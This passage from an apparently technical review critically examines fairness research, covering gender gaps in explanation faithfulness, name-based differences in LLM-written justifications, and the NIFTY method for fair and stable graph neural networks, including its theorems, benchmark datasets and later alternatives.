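That conclusion doesn't follow from balanced text alone, because a model can learn a lopsided rule from it. Suppose a model answers "female" when it sees a female word and "male" otherwise. It classifies every sentence correctly. Comprehensiveness scores an explanation by how far the model's confidence falls when the words the explanation ranks highest are deleted. Deleting "she" changes this model's answer, but deleting "he" has no effect. Because of the model's rule, even a perfect explanation method would score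 worse on the male sentences.

Some of the results suggest this. For a given model, the faithfulness gaps often favoured the same gender whatever the explanation method, and Dhaini and colleagues infer that the direction depends more on the model than on the method. Two of their faithfulness measures mask each word in proportion to its score instead of deleting words. On these measures, gaps occurred in more than 95% of GECO runs, but in fewer than 40% of runs on COMPAS and fewer than 20% on the stereotype task. On the ordinary deletion measures, the share fell less, to 63% and 71.5%.

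The results for RoBERTa on GECO are better evidence that explanation methods contribute to the gaps. Gradient-based explanations of this model rarely differed in complexity between the genders, while LIME and SHAP explanations nearly always did. The model and sentences were the same, so the methods must account for the contrast. However, complexity measures how many words an explanation relies on and indicates little about whether the explanation is accurate. A more decisive test would use pairs of sentences that differ only in gender and have the same correct answer.

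Large language models raise a separate issue because they can write their own justifications. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet, to justify fixed decisions about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk. The two versions of each prompt differed only in the person's name or another sign of group membership. The 400 pairs of answers differed by 30 words on average, and all eight measures showed significant disparities. Most of the measures concern style, such as length, tone and reading level. One compares a justification with the same model's case for the opposite decision, but Veldanda accepts that this is only a rough proxy for faithfulness.

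The significance tests have the same weakness as Balagopalan and colleagues' tests. Veldanda tests whether the absolute difference within each pair is greater than zero, but almost any two texts differ in length. The study reports no comparison between two names from the same group, which would show how much the texts differ when the group stays the same. The signed differences are more informative, but only 4 of 25 were significant, and they were not all in the same direction. Women received justifications that were 17 words longer on average than men's, while Muslim applicants received fewer distinct reasons than Christian applicants. Telling the models to ignore personal characteristics or treat everyone equally did not significantly reduce the differences in length or tone.

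### Effects on human decisions

To estimate the harm from fidelity gaps, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer who sees a model's prediction and an explanation of it. They kept average fidelity at 85% and gradually widened the gap between men and women. The officer's chance of a correct decision depended only on whether the model was right and whether the explanation was good:

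| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 92.8% | 90% |
| Model wrong | 65.0% | 68% |

The gap in correct decisions widened as the fidelity gap did. The researchers estimated that unequal explanations could cause more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants.

The figures for good explanations come from an experiment in which people judged the sentiment of beer reviews with LIME's help. The researchers chose the figures for poor explanations because they seemed reasonable, so they assumed the harm that the simulation was meant to estimate. The assumed harm is also small. If the model is right 90% of the time, replacing every good explanation with a poor one lowers the officer's accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

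In the 2022 study's doctor example, misleading explanations create too much trust. In the table, by contrast, a poor explanation makes the officer more likely to notice that the model is wrong, and the harm comes from rejecting correct predictions. Which effect is more realistic probably depends on whether the poor explanation looks plausible. A diagnosis that cites fever and heart rate is more convincing than a random list of features.

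Balagopalan and colleagues based their assumption partly on an experiment in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019). When the classifier was 76% accurate, low-fidelity explanations reduced the trust that people reported, while high-fidelity ones made no significant difference. When it was 97% accurate, both kinds of explanation reduced reported trust, yet people accepted more of its predictions with high-fidelity explanations than with none. Reported trust therefore does not reliably predict people's decisions.

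Even an accurate explanation may not protect the group that a model treats unfairly. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes an experiment in which people made decisions with the help of a biased model. Explanations helped them recognise the unfairness when the model used gender directly, but not when it used a related feature. Yet people who saw explanations accepted fewer women than people who saw none, while their acceptance of men did not differ significantly. The experiment did not test explanations of unequal quality, but it suggests that people who can see a model's bias will not necessarily correct for it.

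Explanations can also be equally accurate for two groups but less useful to one. One rejected loan applicant might learn that she should pay off a small debt, and another that he needs ten more years of credit history. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, define epistemic fairness as all groups being equally able to understand explanations and act on them. Their survey of more than 300 publications found no existing measure of it.

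## NIFTY: training graph networks to be fair and stable

The research on explanations takes a model as it is, whereas NIFTY changes how the model learns. It starts from the idea that fairness and stability ask for almost the same thing: a person's node representation should barely move when certain parts of their data change. For fairness, that part is the recorded sensitive attribute, as in the flip test. For stability, it is anything else, such as some noise in the features or a missing link. Agarwal and colleagues write the two requirements as

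$$\mathrm{ENC}(\tilde{u}^s) = \mathrm{ENC}(u) \qquad \lVert \mathrm{ENC}(\tilde{u}) - \mathrm{ENC}(u)\rVert \le L\,\lVert \tilde{b}_u - b_u\rVert$$

where ENC is the GNN that computes the representation, ũˢ is person u with the attribute flipped, and ũ is the same person with slightly altered data. The vector b lists a person's features and links, and L limits how much the network can magnify a change in them.

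### How training works

In each round of training, NIFTY makes altered copies of the graph. In one copy, every feature except the sensitive attribute has a 10% chance of receiving random noise, and every link has a 0.1% chance of disappearing. In another, the sensitive attribute takes its opposite value.

The GNN then computes each person's representation in the original graph (z) and in an altered copy (z̃), and NIFTY penalises the distance between them:

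$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathbb{E}_u\Big[\tfrac12\big(D(t(z_u), \mathrm{sg}(\tilde z_u)) + D(t(\tilde z_u), \mathrm{sg}(z_u))\big)\Big]$$

D is the cosine distance, which is zero when two vectors point the same way. A small extra layer, t, learns to map one representation onto the other, and sg marks the vector that training holds fixed while it adjusts the other.

A network could make this loss zero by giving everybody the same vector, which would be perfectly fair, perfectly stable and useless. NIFTY therefore combines it with the ordinary classification loss, which penalises wrong predictions:

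$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_c + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_s$$

A larger λ puts more weight on fairness and stability. Agarwal and colleagues used 0.6 in their main experiments, although a λ of 0.1 already reduced one network's unfairness score by 94% on German Credit.

NIFTY also changes the network itself. Each layer updates a person's representation by multiplying it by one matrix, W_a, and the sum of the neighbours' representations by another, W_n:

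$$h_u^k = \phi\Big(W_a^k h_u^{k-1} + W_n^k \sum_{v \in N(u)} h_v^{k-1}\Big)$$

Here φ is a simple non-linear function. NIFTY divides W_a by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. If W_a can at most triple a vector's length, dividing it by 3 gives a matrix that never lengthens a vector. NIFTY leaves W_n unchanged.

### What the theorems guarantee

According to the first theorem, changing a person's features or links moves their representation by at most the size of the change times the product of the layers' spectral norms. But the proof doesn't cover changes to links, because it drops the part of the formula that involves neighbours. Agarwal and colleagues justify this by how rarely a link disappears, but someone who loses a link loses that neighbour's whole message, and nothing limits W_n. The loss isn't that rare either. In the largest of their three graphs,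 people have 96 links on average, so roughly 9% of them lose at least one link in each noisy copy. With several layers, the proof also misses changes to a person's own features that travel to the neighbours and back, though the experiments used a single layer.

The second theorem applies the same bound to fairness. Flipping the sensitive attribute from 0 to 1 changes the input by exactly 1, so the representation can change by at most the product of the spectral norms. After normalisation each norm is 1, so the bound is also 1, but fairness requires a change of 0. An encoder that copies the sensitive attribute into the representation meets the bound exactly, and a classifier could then approve all the men and refuse all the women. The theorem shows only that the network doesn't magnify the flip. *Model-to-Data Distillation for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) nevertheless credits NIFTY with theoretical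 guarantees for counterfactual fairness.

If a representation is exactly the same after the flip, any classifier that uses it will give the same answer. In a final proposition, Agarwal and colleagues make the stronger claim that the prediction is statistically independent of the sensitive attribute. Their proof assumes that the representation is already independent of the attribute, which doesn't follow from passing the flip test.

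Suppose an encoder ignores race but uses postcode, and 80% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants live in postcode A. Flipping an applicant's race doesn't change the encoder's output, so the encoder passes that test. A classifier that rejects everyone in postcode A and approves everyone else would still approve 20% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants, a parity gap of 60 percentage points.

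### Graphs built from tables

Agarwal and colleagues tested NIFTY on three graphs that they made from ordinary tables of data:

| Graph | People | Links | Sensitive attribute | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 22,242 | Gender | Good or bad credit risk |
| Recidivism | 18,876 | 321,308 | Race | Whether a defendant on bail will reoffend |
| Credit Defaulter | 30,000 | 1,436,858 | Age (25 or under, over 25) | Missed card payment |

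These tables contain no relationships between people, so the researchers linked any two people whose features were similar enough, with cutoffs of 80%, 60% and 70% of the maximum similarity, respectively. German Credit also has the faulty sex code described earlier, so its gender groups are unreliable.

### Gains and costs

NIFTY can be added to any GNN, and Agarwal and colleagues tried it with five. The unfairness score fell by 92.01% on average. The instability score, the percentage of test cases whose predicted label changes when noise is added to the features, fell by 60.87%. Both scores improved in all 15 combinations of network and graph, which is strong evidence that the training works as intended.

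They also wrote that NIFTY did this without sacrificing predictive performance, but AUROC fell in 12 of the 15 combinations. The table shows four of these combinations before and after NIFTY. GCN and GraphSAGE are two standard GNNs. F1 combines the share of favourable predictions that are correct with the share of truly favourable cases that the model finds.

| Graph and network | AUROC | F1 | Unfairness score | Parity gap |
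|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, GCN | 74.0 → 70.3 | 80.1 → 82.0 | 21.36 → 1.12 | 41.94 → 15.08 |
| Recidivism, GCN | 86.5 → 81.4 | 77.5 → 69.2 | 9.02 → 0.84 | 8.49 → 3.16 |
| Recidivism, GraphSAGE | 91.3 → 92.4 | 81.6 → 82.1 | 6.39 → 0.46 | 1.82 → 6.43 |
| Credit Defaulter, GCN | 73.0 → 71.9 | 82.0 → 82.0 | 2.04 → 0.63 | 10.76 → 12.40 |

The parity gap narrowed in 13 of the 15 combinations, although NIFTY doesn't target it directly. It widened in the other two, both shown in the table. With GraphSAGE on Recidivism, it more than tripled, even though almost no predictions still depended on a person's recorded race.

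An ablation, which removes one component at a time, suggests where the costs come from. These are the results for the GCN on Recidivism:

| Version | F1 | Unfairness score | Instability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 77.5 | 9.02 | 21.97 |
| Normalised weights only | 67.5 | 2.61 | 13.69 |
| New loss only | 76.2 | 1.64 | 13.98 |
| Both | 69.2 | 0.84 | 13.28 |

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that both components are necessary, but the new loss alone produced most of the improvement and reduced accuracy only slightly. Adding normalisation lowered F1 by a further 7 points and the unfairness score by only 0.8, which is within the variation between runs.

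The German Credit results are harder to interpret because a model can do well there by approving everyone. About 70% of the customers are good risks, so such a model finds every good risk and is right 70% of the time. Its F1 is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 1}{0.7 + 1} \approx 0.82$$

and its unfairness score, instability score, parity gap and opportunity gap are all zero. The sample run that Agarwal and colleagues published with their code comes close to this. It has an F1 of 0.8235, no label changes in either test and a parity gap of about 1 point. Its AUROC of 0.72 shows that the model still ranked customers by risk, but it put nearly all of them on the approved side of the cutoff. A bank with a stricter cutoff might find that flips change more decisions. On this dataset, an F1 of about 82 alongside excellent fairness scores is therefore no evidence of a good model.

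### Does the graph help?

The links in these graphs come from the features, so they may give a model no new information. Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, checked this by including an MLP, which ignores the graph. They also tested three networks with real links, two from regions of the Slovak social network Pokec and one of 403 NBA players connected through Twitter.

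| Graph | AUROC: MLP | GCN | NIFTY | Parity gap: MLP | GCN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 72.5 | 73.8 | 69.3 | 7.25 | 36.67 | 4.79 |
| Recidivism | 90.7 | 88.8 | 81.3 | 0.76 | 7.43 | 5.04 |
| Credit Defaulter | 71.4 | 67.6 | 68.9 | 2.26 | 11.47 | 8.56 |
| Pokec-z | 70.8 | 74.9 | 70.5 | 2.76 | 4.76 | 3.51 |
| Pokec-n | 72.1 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 6.57 | 7.84 | 5.66 |
| NBA | 72.5 | 77.0 | 69.3 | 4.00 | 2.03 | 6.21 |

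On Recidivism and Credit Defaulter, the MLP was both more accurate and fairer between groups than NIFTY. Someone who wanted a small parity gap on those datasets would do better to discard the artificial graph than to correct for it. On German Credit, NIFTY had the smaller parity gap, although the MLP's gap varied a lot between runs. This contradicts Qian and colleagues' statement that the MLP beat the fairness methods on every measure. On the real networks, the links helped the GCN, but NIFTY lost that benefit and was slightly less accurate than the MLP. Qian and colleagues did not report the unfairness score, so their results don't contradict NIFTY's success on the flip test.

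They also found a flaw in the 2021 comparison between NIFTY and FairGNN, which trains a GNN against an adversary that predicts the sensitive attribute. Training produces a slightly different model after every round, and researchers have to choose one. Agarwal and colleagues chose the NIFTY model with the lowest loss on validation data, but the FairGNN model with the highest validation AUROC. FairGNN's own developers had instead chosen the fairest model among those that were accurate enough.

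Qian and colleagues retuned both methods and applied the same rule to each. On German Credit, FairGNN's parity gap fell from 38.1 points to 1.8 and NIFTY's from 15.1 to 4.8, which gave FairGNN the smaller gap. The order also reversed on Credit Defaulter, but NIFTY kept its lead on Recidivism. The choice of rule clearly matters, but the results are also noisy. They report NIFTY's parity gap on German Credit under the lowest-loss rule twice, as 8.16 points and as 1.09.

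They then built seven new datasets in which the graph helps prediction but also adds bias. NIFTY did best on a revised German Credit graph, where it beat the MLP on both AUROC (80.1 vs. 72.5) and parity gap (4.3 vs. 7.3). On two fully synthetic graphs, it widened the GCN's parity gap, from 11.0 to 15.8 points on one and from 22.0 to 31.9 on the other. FairGNN reduced both gaps to under 2 points.

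These datasets have problems too. To make the German Credit links informative, the researchers deleted 4,000 links between good and bad risks and added 2,500 between people with the same outcome. The new links therefore partly reveal the outcomes, which a bank would not know in advance. Another dataset is used to predict whether an athlete plays basketball or baseball, with race as the sensitive attribute. Race and sport are so closely related in this dataset that even a perfect predictor would have a parity gap of about 86 points.

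Loveland and Koutra (2024), in *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness*, found that GNNs can become less fair to people whose neighbourhoods are unlike those in the training data. Similarity graphs are poorly suited to studying this because most of their links join people with the same outcome. The paper offers three alternatives with real links: crowd workers, Facebook users at one university, and Pokec users.

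### Modelling what a flip leaves out

Other researchers have tried to improve the counterfactual itself. Like other critics of the flip, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022) object in *Learning Fair Node Representations with Graph Counterfactual Fairness* that race also affects where people live and whom they know. They add that the race of a person's contacts can affect the prediction for that person.

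Their method, GEAR, works on a small subgraph around each person. It learns to describe the people in the subgraph while revealing as little as possible about their sensitive attributes. It then changes the attribute of either the person or their neighbours and uses the description to generate new features and links to match. Like NIFTY, it trains the GNN to give the person similar representations in every version of the subgraph.

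Ma and colleagues tested this on 2,000 simulated people whose true causal model they knew, so they could calculate what would really have changed. Counterfactual changes altered 20.8% of predicted labels for NIFTY with a GCN, 10.1% for the plain GCN and 0.2% for GEAR. The figure for NIFTY varied widely between runs, and with GraphSAGE, NIFTY did slightly better than the plain network (14.7% against 17.2%). The simulation also includes exactly the influences that GEAR was designed to handle. Even so, it shows that training on flips can fail to produce fairness in Kusner and colleagues' causal sense.

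On Recidivism, Ma and colleagues had to estimate a causal model from the data. NIFTY reduced the GCN's rate there from 13.2% to 3.1%, and GEAR's rate was 0.3%. But GEAR had a larger parity gap than NIFTY (5.8 points versus 3.6), so greater causal fairness did not bring greater equality between groups.

*Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* argues that the people GEAR generates are still unrealistic. One alternative is to search the data for a real person with a different sensitive attribute, the same outcome and similar features. *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual* (2023) combines a module for selecting counterfactuals with a causal model of how bias enters the graph. Using real people as matches avoids impossible ones, but a woman's match may be a man with the same salary, so the comparison has the same weakness as the flip test.

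### Working on the gap between groups

Another approach is to reduce the parity gap inside the network. The method in *Chasing Fairness in Graphs* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2023) first combines information from neighbours as usual, then pushes the groups' average representations together. In *FairProp*, Kariotakis and Konar (2026) do this by constraining the distance between the averages. They criticise NIFTY and similar methods for not specifying how fairness in the representations carries over to predictions, and they derive limits on the parity gap to address this.

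Their limits show that equal averages do not always guarantee a gap of zero. Suppose everyone in one group has log-odds of 2, while half of the other group has 0 and half has 4. Both groups average 2, but their average probabilities are 88% and 74%. The limit for classification therefore depends on the spread within each group as well as the distance between the averages. Equal averages are enough when the output is a weighted sum, as in their regression task.

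*Stable Fair Graph Representation Learning with Lipschitz Constraint* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also uses NIFTY's other main technique, limiting how much a network can amplify a change in its input. The paper derives a tighter limit for networks that learn to mask features related to the sensitive attribute. However, it mainly addresses erratic training, which can occur because the masks are uncertain and the network may overfit to some people when trained for fairness. In NIFTY, stability instead refers to how a trained network responds to altered data.

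### The datasets in later research

NIFTY's datasets remain in use despite the criticism. Nasiri (2025), in *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks*, repeats Qian and colleagues' warning about artificial links but still lists German Credit and Credit Defaulter as possible test data, and also plans to generate better graphs. *Grad2Fair* (2026) evaluates a new method on Recidivism and Credit Defaulter, which it calls "real-world datasets". It compares the method with three others newer than NIFTY, but not with NIFTY itself.

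*Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention* (2026) uses German Credit to test whether software can generate fair graphs. This is an odd choice because the original data contain no links between customers. A fairer graph would correct a pattern that researchers created when they chose which customers to connect.
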